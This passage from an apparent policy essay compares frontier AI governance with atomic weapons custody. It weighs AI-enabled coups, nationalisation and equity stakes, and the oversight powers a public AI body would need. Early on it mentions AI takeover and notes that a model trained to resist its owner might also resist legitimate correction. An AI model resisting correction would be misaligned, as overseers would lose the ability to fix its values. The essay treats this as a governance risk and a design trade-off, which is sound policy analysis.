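and the coup would be worse than no coup. The reply seems right to attack the assumption that a dictator would be safe from his own machines. The figure of a tenth is also a guess with no evidence behind it, and Tom Davidson has argued that rule by one person might be even worse than an AI takeover.

Others proposed training models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. A company could then avoid producing a version that obeys every instruction. The Forethought researchers found this plausible. But a model that can resist its owner may also resist a legitimate correction, and officials who had trained the wrong values into it might be unable to remove them.

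Atomic custody kept the bomb from the people most likely to use it. This is impossible when a model's custodian is also a likely user, so other people need the means to check the custodian. Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. Congress and the courts could get access through hosted accounts, which create no extra copies to guard. They would also need some assurance that they were getting the same model as the White House. Perhaps they could send a fixed set of hard questions from accounts the host could not recognise and compare the answers.

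### The argument over public ownership

The case for nationalizing AI companies became much more prominent in 2026. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says a handful of untrustworthy oligarchs control it. He points out that outsiders can't tell whether laboratory staff are building something that could cause human extinction or exaggerating to impress investors. He is less fair to a draft bill from Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model's release above a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The threshold sets when a regulator must step in, but Ackerman treats it as permission to kill up to 50 people. He may still be right that it is too high.

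Other advocates care more about the government owning part of the AI companies than about it commanding them. According to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and some senior Trump administration officials held early talks about acquiring shares or splitting profits. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes in major companies and say critics overlook the "civic dividends" of those stakes.

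In the R Street essay, Adam Thierer rejects all of these proposals. He argues that competing firms discover which ideas work, and that officials who owned the firms would end up choosing the technology and the winners. He also worries about free speech. A government that owned the most popular models could influence what millions of people read, including advice on how to vote, and this risk has no real parallel in atomic custody. Thierer would rather use broad taxes and general regulations. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, takes a similar view in reply to two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had argued for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna wants the state to act as a referee and to provide places to test new tools.

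Equity stakes, which Thierer describes as soft nationalisation, have little to do with custody. Buying half of Anthropic at its mid-2026 valuation would cost the government about $480 billion and give it votes, dividends, and perhaps some directors who could learn what the company was doing. The government would not hold the weights, and it would have a reason to be lenient with the company, since every delayed release would reduce the value of its shares.

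Full nationalisation would give the government more control and answer Ackerman's complaint about private owners, but it might do little about secrecy. The AEC was publicly owned, and the public did not know how many bombs it had. The government could also get a similar result without buying any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a state project that uses so much computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. Its seven proposed safety features draw on interviews with experts, and the scheme depends on who runs the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open questions about a national project, including its leadership, whether there should be one project or several, and how to stop developers who refuse to take part.

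A single national project might also frighten other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that they could expect the owner to use the technology against them. It proposes instead that allied governments and companies train frontier models together at one site, with several parties sharing the decisions. This would make it harder for any one leader to misuse the project. But it would also let a spy recruit staff from more governments, and Hatz notes that Soviet spying undermined the Manhattan Project's security even though that project had far fewer partners.

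### What a public AI body would have to hold

The lessons of atomic custody suggest some minimum requirements for a public body that took over frontier models, or for a strong regulator that left them in private hands.

| Lesson | Verdict | What the statute would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| A named authority decides on release | Survives | A list of the steps that need approval, and one official who signs |
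| The producer is separate from the user | Fails | Records of the body's own use of its models, open to outside inspectors |
| The custodian needs skilled staff | Survives | Enough people to test, secure and retrain a model without its developer |
| Others hear before a transfer | Survives in altered form | Advance notice of anything irreversible; prompt notice after an emergency shutdown |
| The legislature has an informed committee | Survives in altered form | A duty to inform it that binds companies as well as officials |
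| Custody yields to readiness | Survives | Rules, written in advance, for what replaces custody when it loosens |

Beyond these powers, the body would need physical control of the large training sites, or at least the ability to stop a run there, because otherwise it would learn of a dangerous model only after somebody had made it. It would need a readable copy of each model for its testers, on machines it had secured itself. It would also need part of the decryption key for any model the government wanted to keep under tight control, so that neither the developer nor the defence ministry could run an encrypted copy alone. Little of this requires owning a company's shares or taking over its sales staff or older products.

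The body should not be the only organisation with access to the best model. If it answered to the president alone, a president who wanted to misuse AI would have to win over only one set of officials, and he would probably have appointed them. Truman's power over the stockpile was less dangerous because he could do only one thing with a bomb, and the world would have known within hours. A president could use a model against domestic opponents for years without anyone outside the organisation finding out. The legislative committee and the outside inspectors would therefore need their own staff and budgets, their own access to the model, and legal protection for employees who report misuse.
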